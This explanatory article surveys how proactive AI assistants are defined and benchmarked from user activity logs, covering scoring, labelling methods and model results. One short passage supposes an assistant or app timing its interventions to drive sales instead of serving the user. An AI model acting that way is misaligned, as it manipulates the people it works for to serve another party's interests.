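# Evaluating language models as proactive assistants: when to intervene and what help to offer, judged from user activity logs

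## What a proactive assistant decides and how a decision is scored

A proactive assistant is software that monitors what a person does on a computer or phone and decides, without waiting for a request, whether to offer help. It might suggest a reply to an email, point out a calendar conflict, or do nothing, which is often the right choice. Most digital assistants instead carry out requests that the person types or speaks. Researchers now build proactive assistants on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and Meta and OpenAI each released one to the public in autumn 2026.

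Researchers mostly use benchmarks to measure how well a model does this job. A benchmark is a collection of test cases, each with a recorded answer. Many of the cases come from activity logs, which are time-ordered records of screenshots, open applications, window titles, clicks and typed text. The model receives part of a log and must decide whether to intervene and, if so, what help to offer.

An assistant that has been given a request only has to carry it out well. A proactive assistant has no request, so it must first decide whether help is welcome now and what help to offer. *Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with an email in which John suggests a meeting. A reactive assistant does nothing until the user tells it to schedule the meeting, while a proactive one notices the email and offers to schedule it. A good offer saves the user some effort,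 but a bad one causes an interruption that a reactive assistant would have avoided.

### What counts as proactive

Speaking first is not enough. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of the field, define a proactive intervention by four conditions:

1. The system itself introduces something that the user's instructions did not already contain, such as an opportunity to help, the moment to speak, a new sub-goal or a question.
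2. The system is free to stay silent or to do something else.
3. It chooses on the basis of beliefs about the user's objective, the surroundings and the consequences.
4. Its aim includes a benefit that the user endorses, or a benefit to a shared task.

Working out the wording or the search path for something the user did request does not qualify.

Tang and colleagues give the example of a kitchen timer on a phone, which goes off unprompted but fails the test because the user set the time in advance and left the phone nothing to decide. The ordinary low-battery warning fails in much the same way because it appears at 20% whether the owner is at a desk beside a charger or about to board a plane. A warning at 45% would pass if the phone gave it because the calendar shows a six-hour flight and the boarding pass is on the phone. The phone would then be acting on a prediction of what the owner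 is about to need, and it could have decided not to warn.

Whether autocomplete meets the definition depends on whether the software chooses when to show a completion. If grey text appears after every keystroke, the software makes no such choice, and the second condition fails. A code editor could instead estimate whether the programmer would want a completion at that point and show one only if so. It would then meet the definition, although few people would think of it as an assistant taking the initiative. The look of the interface does not reveal whether the software is making this choice.

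A clarifying question also may or may not be proactive. Suppose someone says "book me a table for Friday" and the assistant asks for how many people. Tang and colleagues count this as proactive if the assistant weighed asking against going ahead and the answer changes what it does next, but not if a protocol requires the question. Benchmarks built on screen and computer logs mostly don't test clarifying questions. In the survey's inventory of 13 benchmarks and studies, those resources test only silence and assistance, while the ones built on search queries, coding tasks and simulated conversations include asking.

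The fourth condition is the hardest to check. A shopping app that times its notifications for when a customer is most likely to buy may satisfy the other three. It fails the fourth if the sale is its only objective, but an activity log would not show that. Azhar (2026), in *Your agent, whose interests?*, sees a possible conflict of interests in Meta's product for a related reason: a digital butler that works becomes the intermediary for everything its user buys.

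Long-term memory and autonomy are not part of the definition of a proactive assistant, though people associate both with it. A warning about an immediate hazard may need no memory, and a system that searches years of history only on instruction is still reactive. Similarly, an assistant can volunteer advice without ever acting on anything, or finish a long, explicit assignment unsupervised without showing initiative.

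### One decision, step by step

John's email also serves to show the whole loop. Lu and colleagues write the assistant's decision as a function:

P<sub>t</sub> = f(E<sub>t</sub>, A<sub>t</sub>, S<sub>t</sub>)

E<sub>t</sub> stands for events in the environment at time t, such as the email arriving. A<sub>t</sub> is what the user does, and S<sub>t</sub> is the current state, such as the content of the open pages. The output P<sub>t</sub> is either a predicted task or nothing.

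While the assistant observes, John messages the user to propose Thursday afternoon. The user reads the message and goes back to a spreadsheet. The log now holds three events, where an event is one continuous stretch of activity, usually in one window.

*Deciding whether to speak.* The assistant can offer help now or wait, and waiting has value because it can still speak later. The user might open the calendar in a minute, which would make the offer unnecessary. Or the user might forget John altogether, and a reminder at the end of the day would be more useful than one in the middle of a calculation. The classic treatment of this choice weighs the expected benefit of speaking against how much the interruption would disrupt the user.

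The assistant has to infer what the user needs. Scheduling the meeting is the obvious guess, but the user may want to decline politely or find the document John mentioned before agreeing.

Tang and colleagues distinguish three ways an assistant can intervene. It can ask ("Do you want to meet John on Thursday?"), assist by providing something the user can reject, such as a draft reply, or act, for example by putting the meeting in the calendar and telling John.

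The user may accept, reject, ignore, correct or undo the assistant's help. Each reaction is information about what this user wants, but Tang and colleagues insist that only explicit consent, not any of these reactions, gives the assistant permission for its next action.

Real systems need not take these steps in order, and there is a good argument against separating them too sharply, since whether to speak depends partly on what the assistant has to say. A user may be equally likely to need help at two moments, yet the assistant should speak at only one of them if its best suggestion at the other is poor or its best action there is risky.

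At the last step of the loop, the assistant gets a reaction only if it has made an offer. If it stayed silent, it gets no information about whether the user could have used help. A log of accepted and rejected offers therefore contains no direct evidence of missed needs, and a system that learns only from acceptance will drift towards offering help when users readily accept it.

### Four outcomes and four scores

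A decision has four possible results, depending on whether the user needs help and whether the assistant offers it. Lu and colleagues call them correct detection, missed need, false detection and non-response. The numbers below describe an invented working day with 100 moments when the assistant could speak. The user needs help at 20 of them, so the base rate is 20%.

| | Assistant speaks | Assistant stays silent |
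|---|---|---|
| User needs help | Correct detection: 16 | Missed need: 4 |
| User does not need help | False detection: 24 | Non-response: 56 |

Non-response, in which the assistant stays silent when the user needs nothing, counts as a success. The formula that Lu and colleagues use for a good outcome gives it the same full credit as an offer the user accepts. A benchmark made up only of moments that call for help cannot measure this restraint.

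Four standard scores follow from the table.

- **Precision** is the share of interventions that met a need. The assistant spoke 40 times and 16 were right, so precision is 16/40, or 40%.
- **Recall** is the share of needs at which the assistant spoke: 16/20, or 80%.
- **The F1 score** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.40 × 0.80 / (0.40 + 0.80), or 53%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a system cannot buy a high F1 with recall alone.
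- **Accuracy** is the share of all moments at which the assistant chose correctly, whether by speaking or by staying silent: (16 + 56)/100, or 72%. For a proactive assistant this is timing accuracy.

None of these numbers means much by itself, as a comparison with three other policies on the same day shows.

| Policy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy | Unneeded offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
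| The assistant above | 40% | 80% | 53% | 72% | 24 |
| A sparing assistant: speaks 10 times, right 8 times | 80% | 40% | 53% | 86% | 2 |
| Always silent | undefined | 0% | undefined | 80% | 0 |
| Always speaks | 20% | 100% | 33% | 20% | 80 |

The assistant that never says anything has higher accuracy than the one that catches 16 needs out of 20. Tang and colleagues warn that constant silence is enough for high accuracy where needs are rare, so they want researchers to report the base rate before anything else. F1 doesn't reward constant silence, but it gives precision and recall equal weight, whatever the user prefers. The first two assistants have the same F1, yet one interrupts its user needlessly 24 times a day and the other twice. Many people would keep only the quieter one, but people with more to lose from a missed deadline might prefer the other.

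F1 also leaves out the 56 moments of correct silence. If the same day is divided into 1,000 moments instead of 100, with the same 20 needs and the same 40 interventions, precision, recall and F1 stay the same. Accuracy rises to 97.2%, while constant silence reaches 98%. The benchmark's designers decide what counts as a moment. They may cut the log into fixed slices of time, or place a decision wherever the user changes window or reaches a new stage of a task. Partly for this reason, Tang and colleagues also recommend counting false interventions per hour. A user can also picture this rate. If the invented day lasts eight hours, the first assistant makes three false interventions an hour.

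In those 16 correct detections, the assistant is right that the user needs help but may still offer the wrong help. Suppose that at eight of them it offers to schedule the meeting when the user wanted to decline it, and the user turns the offer down. Precision is still 40% if an offer counts as correct whenever the user needs help, but it falls to 20% if the user must also accept the offer. Some published precision figures use the first definition and others use the second. A separate score, intent accuracy, measures how often the assistant names the right kind of help when the user needs it.

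### From Lumière to language models

The goal of building a proactive assistant is about three decades old. In a 1994 passage that Azhar quotes, the computer scientist Pattie Maes described software agents as personal assistants that learn from their user. A year earlier, Microsoft Research had started the Lumière project, which worked on the problem in nearly its present form. *The Lumière Project* (1998), by Eric Horvitz, Jack Breese and colleagues, describes the project's use of Bayesian networks, which revise probabilities as evidence arrives. The networks used a person's actions in Excel to estimate what the person was trying to do and how likely they were to want help. The evidence included wandering through menus, pausing suddenly after a burst of activity, and undoing a command.

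The team had first tried the task with people. Excel experts watched novices' screens from another room and sent them typed advice, which the novices believed came from an experimental help system. The experts could often work out what a novice was trying to do, but they found it difficult. Bad advice distracted the novices, who read it carefully and tried the features it mentioned, even when these had nothing to do with their problem. When the experts saw this, they concluded that they had guessed right and sent more of the same advice. A user's acceptance of an offer therefore doesn't prove that the offer was needed.

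Microsoft put a reduced version of the research into Office 97 as the Office Assistant, an animated paperclip better known as Clippy. The product left out Lumière's lasting profile of the user's competence and used simpler, fixed rules to offer unrequested tips. If a document began with "Dear", the Assistant could remark that the user seemed to be writing a letter, regardless of how many letters the user had already written. Such a rule barely meets the third condition in Tang and colleagues' definition because its belief about the user is so limited. Microsoft turned the Assistant off by default in Office XP in 2001 and dropped it from Office 2007.

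The voice assistants that came next mostly waited for commands. Apple bought one of them, Siri, in 2010, and The Economist's *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy* (2026) describes it as "disappointingly moronic". Lumière's designers had to specify in advance which needs the system could recognise, but a language model can read an arbitrary email and name a plausible task. Lu and colleagues used this ability in 2024 to train models that predict tasks from records of coding, writing and daily life. OpenAI brought a modest form of the idea to consumers with ChatGPT Pulse, which, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Knows What You Need Before You Ask*, delivers personalised updates before the user asks.

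### The assistants of autumn 2026

Meta released Muse on 8 September 2026. *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026) describes an agent that works on its own computer in the cloud, connects to the apps a person chooses and remembers enough to "make suggestions unprompted". In one of Meta's examples, Muse turns a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list. A Chinese magazine article, *AI个人助理应该多主动？* ("How proactive should AI personal assistants be?"; 王, 2026), reports Mark Zuckerberg's October figure of 10 million users in a little over 40 days.

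OpenAI followed with dots on 29 September. The user gives a dot a goal and limits on what it may do alone, and the dot works in the background and gets in touch when it needs attention (Fried, *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*, 2026). It can also monitor ongoing work and suggest or complete the next step (Keverenge, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, 2026). OpenAI first offered dots only on its more expensive plans, then extended them to ChatGPT Plus on 2 December. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that they will "find ways to help before you ask".

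Only some of the messages these products send are proactive in the strict sense, so a count of how often an assistant writes first would include messages that aren't. In one example from OpenAI's announcement, a dot notices that the price of a television its user bought a few weeks earlier has dropped by $300, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. This is clearly proactive because nobody told the dot to look. In another example, a dot watches for apartments that match the user's budget and preferences. If the user set up that search, a message about a new listing is closer to the kitchen timer. When Muse checks with its user before it sends an email or makes a purchase, it can't choose to stay silent, so that message also falls outside the definition.

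The products also use different data from most log-based benchmarks, drawing largely on mailboxes, calendars, conversations and connected apps rather than a continuous record of the screen. *Profoundly Proactive* (Siegler, 2026), a commentary by an investor and blogger, describes agents that go through the inbox, the calendar and the to-do list to work out what to nudge their owner about. Siegler thinks the nudges will make this generation succeed, because people who can ask for anything often cannot think what to ask. He adds that an assistant that overdoes it will annoy users until they turn it off, but his impression from early testing, as an enthusiast, is that Muse and dots strike the balance well. Meta's launch text does not report how many of Muse's unprompted suggestions people accept, and without that figure and a count of the needs Muse missed, nobody outside the company can work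 out its precision and recall.

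## How benchmarks establish that a user needed help

Precision, recall and timing accuracy all compare an assistant's decisions with a need label, a record of whether the user needed help at a given moment. An activity log does not contain that information. It may show that someone undid the same edit four times in a minute, but repeated undoing can mean either confusion or deliberate refinement, as Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *GUIDE*, a benchmark built on recordings of people using creative and office software.

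"Needing help" can mean that a person is struggling, wants someone to step in, or could benefit from help without knowing it, as when two meetings in their calendar overlap. Benchmark designers therefore use proxies for this need. Some use requests that people made on their own, and others use offers that annotators judged acceptable. Others rely on users' reports of their own difficulties, or have an author write the need into a scenario.

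### Requests to a chatbot

*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats someone turning to an AI chatbot as evidence that they needed help at that moment. One advantage of this evidence is that nobody prompted the person to seek help. The recording also includes what the person did beforehand, which is the only information a proactive assistant would have had.

Volunteers ran a program called LifeTrace on their own computers over a month. It took a screenshot every second, logged the active application and window title, and started a new event when the user switched applications. The team then dropped events shorter than three seconds, reviewed those longer than an hour, and removed duplicate screenshots.

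The screenshots then went through three privacy stages. First, a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, looked for names, passwords, bank card numbers, faces and similar details. Volunteers then reviewed the screenshots the model had recommended keeping and decided whether to keep, blur or delete each one. Finally, a rule-based filter searched for patterns such as phone numbers and email addresses. The team replaced high-risk screenshots with short descriptions of the scene. They acknowledge that this filtering may bias the data towards less sensitive work, so needs that arise while someone is dealing with a bank or a doctor are probably rare in it.

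The same vision-language model then identified which events involved a chatbot. For each event, it received the application name, window title, duration and up to six screenshots, with the first 500 characters of text from each. It looked for cues such as chat layouts, logos and alternating questions and answers. In ProAgentBench, Tang and colleagues report a 97.6% success rate for this annotation, which they verified by inspecting 100 random events. One hundred pass-or-fail checks cannot produce 97.6%, so the inspectors either scored several things per event or used the sample to support a rate from a larger count. Either way, the figure measures how well the pipeline annotated chatbot use, not how often that use reflected a need for help.

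The result was 28,528 events from more than 500 hours of work, mostly by university students. The model marked 7,222 of them, or 25.3%, as AI-related. That is up to 14 an hour, and few people run into a new problem that often. The splitting rule probably explains part of this high rate. A student who pastes a chatbot's answer into an essay and then goes back to ask for a shorter version creates two AI-related events from one need.

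Some of the labels also look doubtful. About 11% of the AI-related events took place in file-management tools, where people do not normally talk to a chatbot. One cue for AI use is the program name of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI that a programmer can leave open for hours without asking the AI anything.

The larger problem is that the benchmark misses needs that never became requests to a chatbot. It has no positive label for cases where the user asked a colleague, gave up, or forgot an appointment and so didn't know to ask. More than half of the recorded requests are to look up information or answer a knowledge question. An assistant that noticed a double booking would get no credit, although help of that kind is the best argument for having a proactive assistant.

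For the timing test's negative examples, the team picked moments without a request that resembled the moments before real requests, so that a model could not score well just by noticing that the user was idle. This makes the test harder and more realistic, but some of the "no need" labels are likely to be wrong, because a user at such a moment may well have been in difficulty and not asked for help.

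### Offers that annotators would accept

Two years earlier, Lu and colleagues defined need through people's reactions to specific offers of help. Their dataset, ProactiveBench, began with recordings of keyboard and mouse input, browsing and clipboard contents. A language model turned these records into sentences describing what the user did. Nine language models then proposed tasks for each event, and the team kept the five proposals closest to one another in meaning.

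Three annotators marked each proposal "accept", "reject" or "reject all", and the majority label was final. "Reject all" meant that the events suggested no task the user might want to hand over, so that moment counted as one when the user needed no help. If the annotators accepted at least one proposal, the user counted as needing help.

This method can find needs that nobody voiced, including ones the user had not noticed. But the label depends on the proposals. If all five are poor, a real need may go unrecorded, and by keeping the five most similar proposals, the team may have discarded an unusual one the user would have liked. The annotators were also judging someone else's activity, so they could accept an offer without having their own work interrupted.

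ProactiveBench has 6,790 synthetic training events, which GPT-4o helped generate across 136 invented scenarios, and 233 test events from real users. People could not judge every new proposal a model might make about the test events, so Lu and colleagues trained a reward model to imitate the annotators' verdicts. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 1,640 annotated entries and tested it on another 120. It reached an F1 score of 91.8%, compared with about 67% for GPT-4o in the same role.

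The 67% figure is weaker than it looks. The published agreement rates imply that the 120 entries contain 30 cases of each of the four possible outcomes, so the counts can be calculated.

| What the annotators thought | Cases | GPT-4o agreed | Reward model agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The offer was welcome (correct detection) | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| The offer was not needed (false detection) | 30 | 0 | 30 |
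| Silence was right (non-response) | 30 | 30 | 26 |
| Silence was wrong (missed need) | 30 | 1 | 24 |

GPT-4o approved the assistant's behaviour in 119 of the 120 cases, including every unneeded offer. A judge that approved everything would have 50% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 66.7%, so GPT-4o's score shows almost no ability to tell good interventions from bad ones.

The reward model is much better, but it is less reliable on silences than on offers. It was right on all 60 offers but only 50 of the 60 silences, and in six of its ten errors it marked silence as correct where the annotators saw a need. The sample is also small, so with 110 correct verdicts out of 120, the true accuracy could plausibly lie between 85% and 95%.

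One published verdict shows how such an error can arise. A user searched for remote-working software and spent about three minutes scrolling through results and switching tabs. The assistant offered nothing. The reward model judged this correct, partly on the grounds that the user had not "indicated a need for assistance". The verdict may be right, but the lack of a request is a poor reason for it. The prompt also told the reward model to minimize interruptions and accept only valuable tasks, so the line between need and no need depends partly on how the researchers worded the prompt.

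This reward model scores every agent on the 233 real events. The best F1 on those events, 66.5%, measures agreement with a model that imitates three annotators, who were judging what someone else would want.

How much people agree on such judgements depends on the question. Lu and colleagues report that their annotators were consistent about 92% of the time on the 120 test entries. Only half of those entries deserved approval, so chance agreement would be near 50%, and 92% is a good result. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026) found far less agreement on a related task. Three annotators used the same rubric to mark where someone should step in during 56 actions by an AI agent. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions, and all three never flagged the same action.

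The two annotators who agreed best gave the same verdict on 48 of the 56 actions (86%), but mainly because both left most actions unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, with 0 meaning chance level and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was only 0.35 for that pair and −0.18 for the pair who agreed least. These annotators were supervising software, and people may agree more about when to help a person. Still, the contrast suggests that judging a concrete offer is easier than picking the right moment from an unmarked record. If so, using specific proposals makes ProactiveBench's labels more reliable but also limits what they can capture.

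### What users say about their own difficulties

Users know things about their own work that annotators cannot see. Yang and colleagues asked 54 novices to think aloud while working in programs such as Photoshop and Excel. A remark such as "How do I align this?" reveals a need even when the screen shows only a moving cursor. The team identified moments of need from such remarks and from switches to outside help such as Google or YouTube, and moments without need from confident remarks. A language model drafted the labels, and the researchers kept 79% of them after review.

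The models under test receive the screen content but not the narration, so the label rests largely on evidence they don't have. The team also trimmed one in eight of the retained clips to remove visible signs, such as the user opening a search page, that would have revealed the answer.

Think-aloud labels work best for clear cases. Moments when the user sounds neither lost nor confident get no label, though much of ordinary work is probably like that. Puzzled remarks are also not always requests for help. In *Is This It?*, Bohus, Andrist and colleagues (2024) recorded nine people following instructions from an assistant in a mixed-reality headset, for example to change a computer's hard drive. Of 284 utterances, 42% were self-talk and only 38% were requests for assistance. People said "Ok" alone 33 times: 12 times to mark the end of a step, 11 times as self-talk, and 10 times to acknowledge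 the system. "This is not going in" was a request for help, though grammatically a statement. Because thinking aloud produces self-talk by design, labeling every puzzled remark as a need for help will overcount needs.

A more direct method is to let users mark their own needs. For *JARVIS-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 42 people log meals, work, travel and other parts of their lives in a phone app for 28 to 44 days. Participants could flag an entry as a moment when they needed an assistant's help and explain why. Zhang and colleagues criticize earlier benchmarks, including ProactiveBench and ProAgentBench, for often defining proactivity from the system's side. This criticism applies more to ProactiveBench than to ProAgentBench, whose labels are at least based on users' actions.

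Participants flagged about 5% of their real entries. This is one of the few estimates of how often people feel they need help in ordinary life, but it depends on how diligently they flagged entries. An unflagged entry could mean that the participant needed no help, did not notice needing it, or was too tired to flag it.

Zhang and colleagues test models on photographed entries from days when the participant had given a reason for wanting help. That leaves 254 entries from 15 people, of which 111 (44%) are flagged, compared with the base rate of 5%. An assistant that offered help at every entry would get an F1 of 61% on this test set, but less than 10% at the base rate. Even with good labels, a score can therefore be misleading if the selection of test cases changes how common the needs are.

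### Needs that an author writes into a scenario

Authors who invent a user can also decide what that user needs. In *ProactBench* (2026), a conversation benchmark unrelated to ProactiveBench, one user asks what usually goes into a design review package for a small streetscape and mentions in passing that the coordinator is absent. The benchmark defines the need as the unstated risk that nobody is looking after the schedule. The assistant sees only the conversation, and its reply counts as proactive if it addresses that risk.

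This gives the researcher a definite answer about whether the user needed help, which no recording of a real person can provide. But the answer depends on the author's inference being right. A real user might have found a stand-in for the coordinator a week earlier, and would then find the warning tiresome.

Independent readers often doubt planted needs too. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write 400 scenarios, which include moments when help would come too early or too late. Two people reviewed each scenario, checking among other things whether the events supported the need. Both reviewers approved only 53.5% on the first audit, and the team eventually revised 111 scenarios. Such checks can remove implausible needs, but as Pei and colleagues note, a designed set cannot show how often each need occurs in everyday life.

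Invented needs may also differ from real ones. Bohus and colleagues compared their recordings with OpenEQA, a benchmark whose question writers watched videos filmed in homes and imagined themselves using an assistant. The writers came up with questions like "How can I clean the room?", while people in the middle of a task asked questions like "How much force should I use on the handle?" The word "it" appeared in 21% of the real utterances and 3% of the imagined ones, because people doing a task refer to objects in front of them.

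### Burstiness and invented timing

Language models also space out needs differently from people. Human activity tends to come in bursts, with many actions close together and then a long pause. The burstiness parameter, which *Computational Human Dynamics* credits to Goh and Barabási, expresses this as a single number computed from the gaps between consecutive events:

B = (σ − μ)/(σ + μ)

μ is the average gap and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the gaps vary. *Computational Human Dynamics* (2019) gives these reference points for B. If all gaps are equal, σ is zero and B is −1. If events occur at random at a constant average rate, σ equals μ and B is 0. As the gaps become extremely uneven, B approaches 1.

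Suppose someone consults a chatbot eleven times, with nine gaps of one minute and one gap of 91 minutes. The average gap is 10 minutes and the standard deviation is 27 minutes, so B = (27 − 10)/(27 + 10), or about 0.46. If the same person had consulted it exactly every 10 minutes, the average gap would be the same but B would be −1.

In the ProAgentBench recordings, Tang and colleagues found a burstiness, B, of 0.787 for people's interactions with AI. When they had a language model predict at each of the same candidate moments whether the user would interact, B fell to 0.166. These values mean that the standard deviation of the gaps between interactions was 8.4 times the average gap for people and 1.4 times for the model. Any nights and lunch breaks in the recordings were there for both, so the difference came from which moments the model picked.

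The exact size of the gap is uncertain. *Measuring burstiness for finite event sequences* (2016) shows that B depends strongly on the number of events and proposes a corrected version. *Measuring and Modeling Bursty Human Phenomena* (2024) states that σ cannot exceed roughly μ√(n − 1) for n events. B therefore cannot go much above 0.5 for a sequence as short as the invented one above, and a value of 0.787 requires about 70 events. This limit does not explain the model's 0.166, since even a handful of events could produce a higher value, but a precise comparison would need sequences of similar length. Some of the human burstiness may also come from the recording method, since one conversation spread over several window switches produces many short gaps.

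Even with these reservations, the result is a reason to be cautious about synthetic logs. When requests arrive almost at random, the time since the last one is of little use in predicting the next. Human requests come in bursts, so a request a minute ago makes another likely soon, while an hour without one suggests that the quiet will continue. An assistant trained on randomly spaced requests would not learn to hold back during long quiet stretches, when interruptions are least useful.

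Tang and colleagues also trained models on both real and synthetic data. A Llama model fine-tuned on 741 real examples from ProAgentBench reached 74.0% timing accuracy, against 62.1% with the same number of synthetic examples. The spacing of requests may not explain the difference, because the real examples came from the same dataset as the test and shared its definition of need, which would help a model however the requests were spaced. Tuning a generator until its logs reached a B of 0.787 would also not be enough to make their timing realistic. B ignores the order of the gaps between requests, so bursts with the right shape could still fall in the wrong part of the task.

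### Two cases that test the labels

Two imaginary users show how much the choice of label matters. One is stuck on a programming puzzle but is enjoying it and does not want help. The other runs into trouble with a spreadsheet at 10:00 and asks a chatbot about it at 10:10. The table gives the label each method would probably assign in each case.

| Source of the label | The puzzle | The late request |
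|---|---|---|
| Request to a chatbot | No need | Need at 10:10 only |
| Annotators judging offers | Need, unless the log shows that it is a game | Need from 10:00, if the log shows the trouble |
| Think-aloud remarks | Need, if the person sounds puzzled | Need from the first puzzled remark |
| The user's own flag | No need | Need, at whichever entry the user flags |
| An author's scenario | Whatever the author decides | Whatever period the author chooses |

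The chatbot method labels the puzzle case correctly, but for a weak reason, since it would give the same label to someone who was stuck and miserable and had not thought of asking for help. Annotators and think-aloud labellers are likely to mislabel the case because they see the person struggling and infer that they want help. Only the user's own flag reliably distinguishes the person playing from the person who is stuck and miserable. An author can stipulate the label, but the test is fair only if the log also contains some sign that the person is playing.

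In the spreadsheet case, an assistant that offered the right formula at 10:02 would have saved the user eight minutes. Under the chatbot method, 10:02 has no positive label, and if the researchers had sampled that moment as a negative example, the offer would count as a false intervention. The way ProAgentBench selects negatives makes this more likely, because the activity at 10:02 would closely resemble the activity just before a request.

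Such delays are probably common. Bohus and colleagues observed that the confusion behind a question was often visible before the person asked it. Tang and colleagues searched the ten minutes before each AI-related event for the screenshots most similar to the conversation that followed. Most of these screenshots were recent, but some were from several minutes earlier. In their main experiments, models receive only the previous five minutes of activity, so a model run at 10:10 would not see the start of the spreadsheet trouble.

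The user may also have wanted those ten minutes. Many people prefer to try by themselves first, and an offer at 10:02 would have been as unwelcome to them as a hint to the puzzle solver. The log would look the same in both cases, so a need label would have to record both when the trouble began and when the user started to want help. Only the user can supply the second time.

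## Deciding when to intervene as a yes-or-no prediction

Once each test moment has a need label, deciding when to speak becomes a binary classification problem, and researchers can score it in the same way as a spam filter. In ProAgentBench, Tang and colleagues write the decision as

B<sub>t</sub> = f(U, O<sub>1:t</sub>), where B<sub>t</sub> is 0 or 1

U is what the assistant already knows about the user, such as occupation, preferences and records of past interactions. O<sub>1:t</sub> is the activity log up to time t. An output of 1 means "offer help now" and 0 means "stay silent". The model writes an offer only after outputting 1, and Tang and colleagues score the offer's content separately.

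### How ProAgentBench sets the test

In the formula, the model receives the whole log, but in the main experiments it receives only the last five minutes. Tang and colleagues tried windows from ten seconds to ten minutes and found that timing scores rose gradually as the window grew. They chose five minutes because a longer log takes more compute to process and does little to improve the model's accuracy in predicting what kind of help to offer.

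They also split the data by time, so that a model trains on earlier events and makes predictions about later ones, as it would in use. A random split would make the test too easy because requests to chatbots come in bursts. Two moments from the same conversation could land on opposite sides of the split, and the model could recognise the conversation instead of predicting a need.

The model never uses one person's records to predict another's needs, but some versions of the assistant look up the same user's earlier records. Results from those versions show how well a system predicts the needs of a user whose history it has, which may be easier than predicting a new user's needs.

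The test uses hard negatives, which are moments without a request that resemble the moments before a request. This keeps idle time from inflating the scores, but it also means the scores measure performance only on the moments of the day that are difficult to classify.

### Six models and a trivial policy

Tang and colleagues first tested six models zero-shot, with instructions but no worked examples or training on the task. The last column below gives the false-positive rate, which is the share of moments without a need at which the model offers help. This rate is not in their table but can be calculated from the other figures.

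| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.4% | 60.8% | 81.1% | 69.5% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.3% | 55.5% | 93.4% | 69.7% | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% | 54.7% | 85.7% | 66.7% | 71% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.9% | 52.7% | 96.2% | 68.1% | 86% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 53.0% | 51.6% | 97.0% | 67.4% | 91% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51.7% | 50.9% | 94.4% | 66.1% | 91% |
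| Always intervene | 50.0% | 50.0% | 100% | 66.7% | 100% |

Accuracy, precision and recall together determine the share of test moments that are positive, meaning that the user needs help. That share is 50% for all six models, within rounding error, so the test set must be evenly split between need and no need. On an evenly split set, the false-positive rate equals recall + 1 − 2 × accuracy. For DeepSeek-V3.2 that is 0.811 + 1 − 1.288, or about 52%.

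The bottom row is the always-intervene baseline, which ignores the log and offers help every time. It is right half the time and never misses a need, so its F1 is 66.7%. The six models have F1 scores between 66.1% and 69.7%, so the best model beats the baseline by three points on this measure.

F1 behaves this way because it rewards offering help more often, even when the offers are random. On this test set, a policy that offers help at random in a share q of moments has a precision of 50% and a recall of q, so its F1 is q/(q + 0.5). Its F1 is 50% if it offers help half the time and 66.7% if it always offers help.

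A more careful assistant can easily score a lower F1 than this policy. An assistant that catches half of all needs and disturbs the user at only one in twenty of the other moments would have 91% precision and 72.5% accuracy, both far above every model in the table. Its F1 would be 64.5%, below all of them.

F1 also gives a questionable ranking of the real models. Qwen3-Max ranks first, just ahead of DeepSeek-V3.2, even though it intervenes at 75% of the moments when no help is needed, compared with 52% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Llama-3.1-8B ties with the trivial policy and ranks below GPT-4o-mini, even though it is better at distinguishing moments when help is needed from moments when it isn't. Accuracy is more informative here because the test set is split evenly between the two, so always intervening or never intervening scores only 50%. By that measure, DeepSeek-V3.2 has some skill and Qwen3-VL-8B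 has almost none.

### Scores that do not fit the test set

Tang and colleagues also tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. With this method, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 tied for the highest F1 score among the prompted models, at 71.3%.

These two results don't fit a test set split evenly between positive and negative moments. On such a set, GPT-4o-mini's precision of 55.6% and recall of 99.5% would give an accuracy of 60.0%, but the published figure is 55.7%. The three numbers are consistent only if about 55% of the moments were positive. DeepSeek-V3.2's figures imply about 56%, and the chain-of-thought rows for Qwen3-Max and Qwen3-VL-Plus are off in the same direction.

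This may be because some long answers had no usable verdict and were dropped from the scoring, which left a different mix of moments. The table may also contain errors. If the mix did change, so did the F1 score for always intervening. With 55.4% positives, that score is 71.3%, exactly the same as GPT-4o-mini's. With DeepSeek-V3.2's implied share of positives, it is 72.1%, slightly higher than DeepSeek-V3.2's own score. The two best F1 scores are therefore weak evidence that reasoning improved the models' timing.

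The chain-of-thought results for the two small models do fit a test set split evenly between moments with and without a need, and they are worse than the zero-shot results. Llama-3.1-8B spoke at 97% of the moments without a need, up from 71%. Qwen3-VL-8B spoke less often than before, but it spoke at only 17% of the moments of need and at 35% of the others, so reversing its predictions would have made them more accurate.

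Asking a model several times and taking the most common answer changed accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points. Random variation between answers is therefore not the main source of error, since voting would have removed much of it. The models consistently lean towards intervening.

Training on real logs helped much more. The fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B reached 74.0% accuracy, well above what the same amount of synthetic data achieved, and an F1 of 78.5%. If its test set was also half positive, these scores imply a recall of about 95% and a false-positive rate of about 47%. By this estimate, the model caught more needs than before and bothered the user less, but it still offered help at nearly half of the moments labeled as needing none.

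Giving the models a structured summary of the user's past habits had a smaller effect. Average accuracy rose from 53.7% to 60.1%.

### ProactiveBench and its "false alarm" column

The first ProactiveBench results, which Lu and colleagues published in 2024, already showed the tendency to speak almost every time. With the reward model as judge, GPT-4o had a recall of 98.11% and a precision of 48.15% on the real events. The best F1, 66.47%, came from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model that the team had fine-tuned on its synthetic data.

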